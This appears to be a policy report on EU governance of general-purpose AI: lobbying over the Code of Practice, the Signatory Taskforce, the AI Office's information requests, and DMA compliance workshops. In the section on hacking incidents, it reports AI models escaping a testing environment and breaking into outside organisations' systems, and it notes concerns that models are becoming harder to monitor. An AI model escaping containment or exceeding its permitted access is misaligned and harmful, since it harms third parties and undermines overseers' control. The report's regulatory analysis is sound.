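Participants disagreed about external evaluation after the first draft. Some called for stricter requirements, and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers warned that there were still few qualified evaluators and that compulsory assessments could turn into a system of prior approval. The drafters recorded these objections in a box explaining their changes.

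The compromise in the second draft specified when a company needed outside assessors and let it rely on internal tests if it could find none. The company could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

The final text is firmer in two respects. It makes outside evaluation the default instead of listing when a company needs it. It also normally limits how long a company can delay publication of evaluators' findings to 30 business days, or about six weeks, whereas the second draft envisaged letting evaluators publish after a 60-day notification period. Providers kept an exemption for models similar to ones already known to be safe, but they did not get outside evaluation made voluntary.

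Providers were more successful on the timing of the report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The first draft required companies to send it to the AI Office before deciding to release a model. Providers feared this implied that they needed approval. The second draft moved the deadline to the release itself, and the drafters wrote that they made the change to address this concern. This is better evidence of influence than any match with a leaked paper, because the people who changed the text gave the reason. The influence was also of an ordinary kind, since the Act does not give the AI Office the power to approve models before release.

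There is less evidence about who asked for the change on public transparency. The first draft would have had companies publish their safety frameworks and model reports with redactions, and it included a question for participants about how burdensome this would be. Under the final text, companies need only publish summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Corporate Europe Observatory does not link this change to a lobbying paper. Companies had an obvious interest in the change, but that does not show that they asked for it.

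### What a match with a lobbying paper can prove

A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much a match should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks the drafters were equally likely to follow the companies on discrimination or their own reading of the Act. Suppose also that the risk had a 90% chance of becoming optional if they followed the companies, and a 60% chance if they followed their own reading. Seeing the change then raises the probability that they followed the companies from 50% to only 60% (0.45 divided by 0.75).

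The removal of the dataset checks is stronger evidence if the drafters had little reason of their own to drop them. If the probability that they would have dropped the checks anyway is 20% rather than 60%, the same calculation gives 82%. The drafters had proposed such checks in three successive drafts, which suggests the lower figure. But they might have concluded that the checks were impractical, or that the Act's duty to have a copyright policy did not extend to them.

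Member states may also have prompted the change, since they followed the drafting and had to assess the result through the AI Board. But their views were not fully independent of the companies', because Google and Microsoft had sent them their papers. A government that objected to the discrimination risk might have been repeating what a company had told it. The identical wording of the two papers suggests that the companies coordinated, but it does not show that they persuaded the drafters.

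Selection is also a problem, because campaigners looking for evidence of influence will naturally report the requests that succeeded. A proper test would count how often each group got what it wanted across all the written comments, including the 354 on the first draft. It would also have to weight the requests by importance, since one deleted measure can matter more than twenty improved definitions.

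### Objections from industry and Washington

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft wrote that the requirements went beyond the Act. The companies had a serious legal argument on discrimination. The drafters kept the measure on external evaluation, for which they could cite a recital of the Act.

The US government objected too. Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter against the Code. According to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. It came some weeks after the third draft, so it cannot be why that draft made assessing discrimination risks optional or softened the copyright measures, but it could have affected the final text. The Trump administration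 had already applied pressure in February, when it threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on large technology companies.

### Protests from lawmakers and civil society

The third draft angered seven members of the European Parliament who had been lead negotiators on the Act for their committees or political groups. They wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that assessing and mitigating various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They were well placed to describe what Parliament had wanted, though the law is the text that Parliament and the member states agreed on.

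5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) pointed out that the shorter list of compulsory risks also weakened other measures. External assessors would examine only the risks that a provider had identified, and a provider could refuse to tell firms building on its model about optional risks it had not selected.

Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would be weakened further without them, even though their presence made the result look more legitimate. Discrimination still did not return to the compulsory list.

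### The last months of drafting

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the Code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at the non-profit The Future Society. Their article is an opinion piece and does not identify a specific meeting or altered clause, but it fits the later complaint by members of Parliament about who had seen the final draft.

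Nemitz and Oueslati also describe a form of pressure that providers could apply without special access. Some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so every provider could bargain with its signature. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them enough to get them to sign. Drafters in that position may soften a measure before anyone asks, and comparing the drafts with lobbying papers would not reveal this.

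The threat not to sign was weaker than it seemed, because a company that refuses still has to comply with the Act. Meta announced in February that it would not sign and still refused after the concessions, while Google and Microsoft signed. The drafters removed the measure on third-party datasets in the same closed final months. The second draft had boxes explaining many of its changes, but the final Code has none, so the public record does not show why they removed the measure.

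## Clarification after signature: the taskforce, expert reports and information requests

The drafters finished the Code in July 2025, and companies then had to apply 40 measures to models that nobody had assessed this way before. Since then, the AI Office has discussed the measures with signatories in closed meetings, and the Commission has published a research report on how to interpret one of the ten safety commitments. In August 2026 the AI Office gained formal powers to question companies, and the Commission can fine those that give false answers.

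### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can raise questions in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first members, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Any company that has signed the Code may join the taskforce, and most had done so by early February, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office must convene the taskforce at least once a year and can call more meetings on its own initiative or at the members' request. Members exchange views on how to apply the commitments and discuss new research. They may also comment on guidance that the AI Office is preparing, though this does not replace its public consultations. The rules of procedure and the list of members are in a public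 document called the Vademecum. The AI Office has promised to register the meetings and publish "high-level summaries" that leave out commercially confidential information.

The Taskforce has met more often than its rules require. In March 2026 it discussed Measures 1.4 and 1.5 of the copyright chapter, on preventing infringing outputs and handling rightsholders' complaints. By 17 July it had reached its fourth meeting, which covered safety as well as copyright. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained how data on a model's use after release can supplement pre-release tests.

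The copyright part of that meeting concerned Measure 1.3, on the programs that collect training data from the web. Companies must publish information about these programs and how they follow robots.txt. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* adds that they must also let rightsholders receive automatic notice when that information changes. The Code already contained these requirements. The summary shows that the AI Office raised the subject, but not whether any signatory was falling short.

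The discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses was more consequential. These clauses in a company's safety framework allow it to relax its approach if competitors release potentially unsafe models. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The AI Office told the Taskforce that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

Suppose the compliance officer's company offers its best model only to vetted customers because the model is good at hacking, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model to everyone. The company could argue that criminals now have the competitor's model anyway, so releasing its own widely would add little risk. The argument has some force for a single release, but if every company uses it in turn, the least careful developer decides how much protection the public gets. The officer also can't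 tell from the AI Office's answer whether a competitor's careless release counts as exceptional, especially if such releases happen several times a year.

The AI Office's answer suggests that it will tolerate these clauses within limits, although it could have argued that they have no place in a framework, because Article 55 contains no exception for what competitors do. This is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, the question on which the Code gives companies the most freedom. The AI Office announced it in a meeting with the companies concerned.

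### Who cannot attend

Only providers can sign the Code, so a writers' association or human rights group cannot join the Taskforce. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but fewer than 30 companies could join the Taskforce's discussions of what the final text meant. Werner compares the Taskforce to an existing one for the EU's code on disinformation. That group is broader because fact-checkers and civil society organisations can sign the disinformation code alongside the platforms.

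The Taskforce's narrow membership matters most where the companies' interests coincide. Although they compete with one another, they all benefit from a permissive reading of marginal-risk clauses, so the AI Office's staff are the only people present with a reason to argue for a strict reading. On Measure 1.3, rightsholders could have told the group whether they can find and use the published information. The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, but third parties have no right to attend.

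Confidentiality is a good reason to keep some discussions closed, since no company will describe its security weaknesses in front of its critics. But that reason hardly applies to Measure 1.3, where companies have to publish the information at issue.

Meta and other non-signatories could join the Taskforce by signing the Code, but the Code affects them even if they don't. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of the alternative methods that non-signatories use. An understanding reached in the Taskforce could therefore influence how officials judge Meta's methods, even though Meta had no part in the discussion and may know of it only from a short summary.

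### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

Civil society does have members on the Advisory Forum, a general advisory body under the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Forum's 174 members come from civil society, academia and industry, and the Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants. They give opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board. The Forum first met on 19 June 2026, almost five months after the Taskforce did.

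The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum elected two co-chairs at the 16 November meeting. One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had criticised the third draft's treatment of discrimination. The other, Catarina Santos Nunes, works for a Portuguese analytics company. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and proposed AI companions and AI agents as subjects for advice. The Office could also ask the Forum about marginal-risk clauses, but the Forum depends on such requests, while any signatory can ask for a Taskforce meeting.

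The Scientific Panel has more influence over enforcement. It consists of 60 independent experts, who held their first meeting shortly before August 2026. If they suspect a model poses a concrete risk at Union level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which gives it grounds to investigate. They can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission may decline to act on either. The Panel is well placed to object to poor testing by a company, but how much risk the public should bear is only partly a scientific question.

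### From "clear responsibilities" to a checklist

Interpretation can also be public. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on Commitment 8, which requires companies to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 of the Code divides these responsibilities into four roles. The table shows how the officer's company might assign them.

| Role | Task | Possible holder |
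|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manage the risks from particular models, including the response to incidents | The heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Assess independently whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit |

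The report concentrates on this measure because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It uses the usual methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and the principle that EU rules should have practical effect. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries and bases its recommendations on both, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

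A hypothetical case shows why a company might need clarification. Its safety lead monitors risk and reports to the head of research. Under the Code, the executive responsible for monitoring should not also run research. The company could argue that it meets the ordinary meaning of these words, since its safety lead does not run research. The surrounding text makes this doubtful, because Measure 8.2 requires adequate staff, money, information and computing power for each role, and she has to ask the head of research for all of them. The measure's purpose counts more clearly against the arrangement, because she cannot check her superior's decisions independently if he can overrule her. The company should probably have her report to someone else, though in a firm of 30 people, proportionality might justify a simpler solution, such as giving her a direct line to the board.

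The report does not bind anyone, and a court would consider it only for the quality of its reasoning. It is neither an amendment to the Code nor a set of formal guidelines, and it presents its subject as a "research question". Even the Code has modest legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the stated reason for abolishing the Commission's power to give codes general validity, which was that codes "have limited legal effect".

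In practice the report will probably carry some weight, since its listed author is the Commission department that contains the AI Office. An inspector would find it awkward to criticise a company that had followed the checklist, and a company that ignored it would probably have to explain why. Following the checklist would not guarantee protection in court, though, because EU law protects expectations only when an authority has given precise and unconditional assurances.

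The report came late, more than fifteen months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. Companies had already described how they allocate responsibilities in their safety frameworks, and some may now have to revise those frameworks. But Meta, campaigners and academics can read the report's reasoning and dispute it, which they cannot do with a discussion in the Taskforce.

### Powers in force since August 2026

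WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists the powers that the Commission has had since 2 August 2026 and exercises through the AI Office. The table adds the Act's main conditions.

| Power | Main condition | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluation | The information obtained is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model, if necessary including its source code |
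| Corrective measures | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for new safeguards, an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk | Changes to achieve compliance, new safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine | The provider has broken the Act, refused information, access or a measure, or given incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

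The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding corrective measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers specific measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The resulting duty would be precise, but it would be based on the provider's own proposal.

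In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes its informal talks with individual providers, called technical compliance dialogues, as "a first tool of choice". The Office expected to continue and perhaps intensify these talks after August, and to use its formal powers where the talks were not sufficient.

### What the first requests asked

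The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had asked some developers of the most advanced models about four other subjects:

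- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release

A company that had commissioned outside tests and filed the results away could infer from the third question that the AI Office also wants to know what it did about them. The questions reveal much less about which answers would be good enough. A developer that requires two people to approve any copying of its model parameters still does not know whether the AI Office would prefer three, or no copying at all. Companies that received no request had to rely on the press to learn what the AI Office was asking.

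The copyright questions clarified less because the duty was already clear. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the compulsory summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. For these developers, the request was the next step in enforcement. If they ignore this request too, the Commission can send another and then fine them for not answering.

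Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether their models are covered, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act is less strict on this last point because it accepts any adequate means of compliance. If Mätzler has understood the requests correctly, the AI Office is starting to use the voluntary Code to assess even companies that refused to sign it.

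Virkkunen also said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Officials may already have had the answers they needed. But the Act's fines for misleading information are tied to formal requests, so companies that cooperated early may have faced less risk of a fine if their answers were misleading.

### Questions about the hacking incidents

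Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to more specific questions. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public (Foo, 2026).

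By 9 October the Commission had requested information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In late November, Uuk described questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were a second request or part of the October one.

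Other developers can infer from them that the AI Office expects a company to revise its risk assessment after an incident, not just repair the fault. The Office is also interested in monitoring, even though the Code sets no minimum for how legible a model's reasoning must be. An officer about to release a model that is harder to monitor now has good reason to prepare an explanation.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption would be hard to invoke for a model that was already on sale. For an unreleased model, the Commission could argue that Article 55 also covers risks from development. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase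 seems to refer to planned trials, not to a model that gets out by accident.

Incident reporting raises a similar problem. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If they are not, the AI Office would depend on companies to volunteer the information, as these two companies did at first.

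As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company or taken any decision against a GPAI provider. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. A decision on this point would be far more useful to other companies than the questions have been, because the Commission would have to give its reasons and a court could review them.

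### Cooperation and companies' own declarations

In the first year, the AI Office had promised to work closely with providers, "in particular" those that followed the Code, according to a Commission text on EUbusiness. Mätzler, who saw this from the companies' side, calls its approach "very cooperative". The approach made sense because many of the duties were new and vague, and fines for honest misreadings would have led companies to say as little as possible. The early warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it kept companies sharing information, although both also had a legal duty to report serious incidents.

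However, officials could not yet require companies to cooperate. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without yet discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission was particularly interested in Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of its cybersecurity risks. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

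Critics object that the system still depends too heavily on what companies choose to declare. The open letter on verifying compute figures, which Uuk summarises, makes this objection about the Act's most demanding duties. Its signatories include The Future Society, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also want officials to verify evaluation results and to follow up the information requests with every available power, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

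GovAI finds the same weakness in the assessment of biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so officials can hardly compare their results. Most evaluations focus on a model's ordinary release and less consistently address programmes that give selected users special access. The AI Office also knows little about how companies respond to worrying results.

The threat of fines makes a false answer riskier only if someone can discover that it is false. The European Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on GPAI models. Its general complaint tool covers AI systems, not the models behind them, so an author who suspects a breach of the copyright duties has no dedicated channel. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to help with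 testing and evaluation.

Checking a test result can take little work once officials have access to the model. Suppose a company reports that its model complied with 2% of dangerous requests. The AI Office tries 100 new requests of the same kind and investigates if the model complies with more than three. This check would prompt an investigation 99% of the time if the true rate is 10%, but only 14% of the time if the report is accurate. A small understatement is harder to detect. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of an investigation is only 35%. Officials would need about 2,000 requests to tell 3% from 2% reliably, which is still manageable for an automated test.

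Such a check shows whether the company reported its results honestly, but not whether its test was good. If the original requests were too crude to get past the model's safeguards, 2,000 more of the same kind would produce the same reassuring figure. To find out what a skilled attacker could achieve, officials would have to design harder tests themselves or hire people who can.

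## Compliance reports and public workshops under the Digital Markets Act

Large platform companies must explain partly in public how they comply with the DMA, whereas signatories of the Code discuss its meaning with the AI Office in closed meetings. Each platform company publishes a yearly compliance report, and in 2024 and 2025 the Commission also held workshops where competitors, app developers and consumer groups could question the companies about their compliance.

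*Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) describes the DMA as binding rules that a few very large technology companies must follow in advance, rather than penalties after the event. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 regulated services, according to the European Commission's annual report on the DMA. Their duties apply directly, starting six months after designation. For example, a gatekeeper must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and must give other firms' smartwatches the same access to its phones as its own watch has. It must also demonstrate that its measures are effective, and the Commission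 can fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover if it fails to comply.

### The annual compliance report

Article 11 requires each gatekeeper to send the Commission a detailed report on its compliance measures within six months of designation. The gatekeeper must also publish a non-confidential summary, and update both documents at least once a year. Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026) compares the first three years of reports by the six gatekeepers that report each March. The table counts the provisions on which that comparison found changes.

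| Gatekeeper | Pages, 2024 | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 | Provisions with changes, 2025 | Provisions with changes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 211 | 211 | 225 | 3 | 7 |
| Amazon | 32 | 178 | 178 | 0 | 1 |
| Apple | 12 | 240 | 299 | 2 | 6 |
| ByteDance | 52 | 56 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 57 | 76 | 79 | 0 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 421 | 433 | 434 | 3 | 7 |

A report's length is a poor guide to how much a company changed. Amazon's report grew more than fivefold in 2025, though the company made no changes to its measures. Across the six companies, the number of changes rose from 10 in 2025 to 27 in 2026. Wolters Kluwer attributes this to gatekeepers waiting in the second year to see whether courts would uphold the Commission's strict reading of the law. Some also used their reports to dispute that reading. In 2025 Meta accused the Commission of making demands outside the scope of the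 DMA, according to Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple criticise European Commission’s approach* (2025).

### Who could ask questions, and when

*Commission organises DMA compliance workshops* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the DMA gives competitors no central role in enforcement, but that the European Commission used workshops to involve them anyway. Before the duties applied, the Commission held four workshops on general themes, such as app stores and messaging. It held one for each of the first six gatekeepers in March 2024 and one for Booking that November. The second round ran from 20 June to 3 July 2025. By mid-July 2026, four months after the third set of compliance reports, the Commission's list of events showed no third round.

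The European Commission set aside eight and a half hours for Apple's first workshop, on 18 March 2024. It gave priority for seats in the room to Apple, businesses that use Apple's services and large associations, with one person per organisation. Journalists, academics and outside lawyers had to follow online. Registration for seats closed at noon on 7 March, the day Apple was due to publish its compliance report, so people had to apply before they could study the report.

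The timetable was better in 2025, when Apple's workshop on 30 June came almost four months after its report. But Apple announced new terms for app developers on Thursday 26 June and presented them at the workshop the following Monday, so developers had little more than a weekend to work out what the new fees would cost them.

*Apple/EU DMA Compliance Workshop whisper-generated transcript July 1 2025* (appfairz, 2025) is a machine-made transcript of the 2025 event. The day had four sessions, on access to iPhone features, the app store, the choice of browser and the transfer of users' data. In each, an official explained the duty, Apple presented its solution, and the moderator, also an official, took several questions at a time from the room or from an online tool. Questioners had to disclose any ties to gatekeepers and could not raise past antitrust cases or open investigations. Officials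 would not take questions themselves, and the moderator stopped a representative of the industry association CCIA Europe who tried to ask them one.

In the first session, Apple spoke for about five times as long as all its questioners together, according to the time stamps. Its opening presentation lasted 62 minutes. Outsiders then asked 17 sets of questions in about 18 minutes, and Apple took about 30 minutes to answer them.

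Some of those questioners were not opponents. Of the eleven who spoke in the room, one represented CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, and two came from ACT | The App Association, a group of app developers that Apple sponsors. ACT's *Giving voice to SMEs* (2025) calls the workshops a rare opportunity for small businesses to be heard. One ACT speaker asked whether users would understand how much they reveal by sharing their Wi-Fi networks. The question was reasonable, but it also let Apple return to its main argument, that the DMA endangers privacy. Apple's critics included groups with far less money. F-Droid, a free-software app store, could send someone to Brussels only because its users' donations paid for the trip, according to its *EC DMA compliance workshops* (2025).

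### What Apple had to say in public

Critics could later use several of the answers. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asked whether other firms' devices would get access to iPhone features free of charge, as the DMA requires. Apple's representatives said access would be free, but added that Apple would not give away its intellectual property. A manufacturer could reasonably worry that Apple would grant free access and then demand patent fees.

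The browser company Vivaldi asked about a November 2024 request to let browsers read the iPhone's parental control settings. Apple had classified the work as a "mild" engineering effort and planned to finish it by March 2026, 16 months after the request. Apple's representatives replied that they would not rush tools that protect children, and that even mild efforts take considerable time. Officials could now compare this schedule with how quickly Apple's own browser had got the same access.

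Apple also disclosed that 94 developers had made 150 requests for access by 25 June 2025. It said that about 20% concerned features that were already available and another 40% fell outside the law. The two examples it described at most length were requests to run iPhone games from external storage and to use the COVID-19 contact-tracing system for a game about passers-by. Both were easy to dismiss, but the audience could not tell how typical they were. Apple has to explain each refusal to the developer and share information on it with the Commission, so officials can examine the other cases.

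### Questions about AI features

The Commission asked all gatekeepers to present their new AI services and explain how these would comply. Kirkwood's *Digital Markets Act Workshops* (2025), an account of three of the workshops, describes widely differing responses. Alphabet spent a long time on AI, Meta held no separate session on it, and ByteDance considered the subject "non-applicable" because TikTok has no chatbot. Apple announced that app developers could use the language model on its phones for free, and said this fully satisfied its duty to give other firms access.

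A representative of LanguageTool, a German company that makes an AI writing assistant, described a different problem. Apple's own assistant, Writing Tools, is built into the iPhone's operating system. Other developers can open it from their apps, but LanguageTool cannot offer its assistant in the same places. He asked whether Apple would change this, perhaps by letting users choose an assistant as they choose a browser, and whether Apple thought the DMA required it to.

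Gary Davis, a senior director in Apple's legal team, answered in about 15 seconds. He said Writing Tools was a feature of iOS and that developers could already offer alternative keyboards. He did not say whether the DMA applied. Because the moderator had grouped five people's questions, Davis could move on to the next question without a follow-up.

His answer did show that Apple was offering to let other companies build on its AI, whereas LanguageTool wanted to compete with it. Calling the assistant a feature of iOS could also help Apple argue that the assistant is not a separate service whose privileges a competitor could demand.

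Alphabet used similar reasoning the next day about AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results. Its representatives said these were part of Search, so users did not need a way to switch to another provider. A representative of news publishers replied that in that case the DMA's ban on favouring one's own services in search should cover AI Overviews, and added that many publishers had lost 50–60% of their visits from Google. Alphabet denied this but declined to release figures.

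Two competing search engines complained that Google's method of anonymising the data it must share with them removed 98–99% of queries. According to Barczentewicz's *EU DMA workshops*, Google shares a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide have entered it within 13 months, so it withholds less common queries even if they contain nothing personal. Alphabet defended the threshold as state of the art and invited its critics to propose something better.

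### Changes and investigations that followed

The best-documented effect of a workshop on a company's terms comes from Apple's first workshop. *The European Commission Is Holding DMA Compliance Workshops, Beginning With Apple Today* reports that Riley Testut, who runs an alternative app store, asked about the Core Technology Fee. Under its new terms, Apple charged €0.50 for each install beyond the first million in a year, so a free app with three million installs would have cost its developer €1 million. In May 2024 Apple exempted developers without revenue and gave small businesses three years without the fee. In June the Commission opened an investigation into the new terms, including the fee. A year later Kyle Andeer, an Apple vice-president, told the second workshop that changes to the business model responded to "many of the questions that were raised here in this room".

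Andeer had an interest in making Apple look responsive, and developers had also complained about the fee elsewhere. Apple made much larger changes in June 2025, after the Commission decided that it had broken the law, but Andeer said it made those to avoid the threat of further large fines.

One of two further changes in Google's 2026 report is that, on new Pixel phones, the browser a user chooses as the default will appear in the row of apps at the bottom of the home screen. Wolters Kluwer attributes this change mainly to pressure from Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for competition between browsers, and considers it evidence that the workshops matter. *Apple Vs The Law* (formularsumo, 2025) reports that the group sent three people to Brussels in 2025. But the change does not extend to other manufacturers' Android devices.

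The second change concerns apps from outside Google's store. At the 2025 workshop, a participant said that security warnings drove users away and asked for a list of trusted developers who would be exempt from them. Alphabet's representatives called this technically unfeasible. By March 2026 the company was planning to register trusted app stores, which users could then install with fewer obstacles. This does not strictly contradict its earlier answer, because registering a few stores is easier than vetting every developer. Google had also agreed to a similar scheme in November 2025, in a proposed settlement with Epic Games in the United States, which may have influenced the plan more than the discussions in Brussels did.

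In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings on subjects that had come up at the workshops. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026), one concerned Google's search data and how Google anonymises it, and the other concerned competing AI services' access to Android features. An official had said at the workshop that the Commission was already examining anonymisation, so the workshop alone did not prompt the first proceeding, but it probably helped officials see which objections Google could answer.

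### Prepared positions and missing figures

Regular observers found much of the second round familiar. Wolters Kluwer's *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop* (2025) says that Apple's lawyers "drummed our ears" with a speech from the year before. Andeer defended the repetition, saying that Apple's worries about privacy and security were worth stating many times. According to Kirkwood, Meta's representatives repeated arguments from a blog post the company had published the previous day.

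The companies were also selective about the data they disclosed. Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance and Meta declined to say how many users had accepted or chosen various options on the use of their data. Alphabet and others argued that such figures do not measure compliance. Barczentewicz, a critic of the Commission's enforcement, agrees and suggests that few people may choose less personalised advertising because they prefer the original service. That could be true, but a confusing screen would also lead few people to choose it, and outsiders need the figures to begin to tell which explanation is right. Alphabet did cite usage figures that supported its case, such as that 82% of Android devices had downloaded an app from outside Google's store.

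The workshops also do not seem to have settled the larger disputes. BEUC's *Cosmetic compliance* (2026), which summarises evidence the group sent to the Commission in the year after the second round of workshops, concludes that six gatekeepers "still likely breach the DMA far too often". BEUC campaigns for consumers and is likely to judge gatekeepers strictly, but the Commission's own open cases suggest that the group's concerns have some basis.

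### The company writes the first version

A gatekeeper first decides what its duty means, then builds a product around that reading and describes it in a report. Everyone else then has to argue against an existing product. Apple's treatment of Article 5(4) shows the problems this can cause. The provision requires a gatekeeper to let developers, free of charge, promote offers to their customers and conclude contracts with them, whether or not they use the gatekeeper's service to do so.

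Apple initially read this as letting developers mention outside offers in an app but not link to them. After talks with the Commission, it allowed links to a developer's website from March 2024, with restrictions and fees. It announced a third plan that August but did not put it into effect. The Commission found in April 2025 that Apple was breaking the law, and Apple announced a fourth plan in June. By then, developers had spent more than 15 months under terms that the Commission considered illegal, while Apple continued to collect its fees.

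The fourth plan allowed links to any destination but introduced new charges. The Commission's decision lets Apple charge developers a fee for bringing them a new customer, but prohibits any other fee for services linked to acquiring customers. Wolters Kluwer counts at least three charges: 2% for the new customer, 5% or 13% for store services, and 5% for Apple's technology. Together they can total €1.20 to €2 on a €10 purchase. Apple maintains that the other charges are for different services, and the Commission was still reviewing the fees in March 2026. Andeer had told the workshop that all developers would move to a single set of terms by January 2026. In its next report, Apple described further changes as proposals under discussion with the Commission, and the Core Technology Fee was still in place.

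It makes sense for the company to go first, since it knows its own software and can judge what is technically possible. Barczentewicz blames the Commission for the confusion and writes that it met companies' pleas for guidance with silence. That is true of the public sessions, but Apple counted more than 170 meetings with the Commission, an average of more than one a week. The moderator called this private dialogue the main instrument of the DMA. Outsiders could question Apple's solution in public, but only Apple told them about the negotiations behind it, and officials did not comment on its account.

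At the workshop, Andeer complained that "no two people agree on what the DMA's substantive obligations mean". The Commission had already responded to that problem in one area with two specification decisions, which told Apple in detail how to give other companies access to iPhone features. An online participant asked whether Apple welcomed them and would like more. Andeer replied that Apple would instead welcome a speedy review by the courts.

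## Specification decisions: Apple's devices and Google's AI assistants

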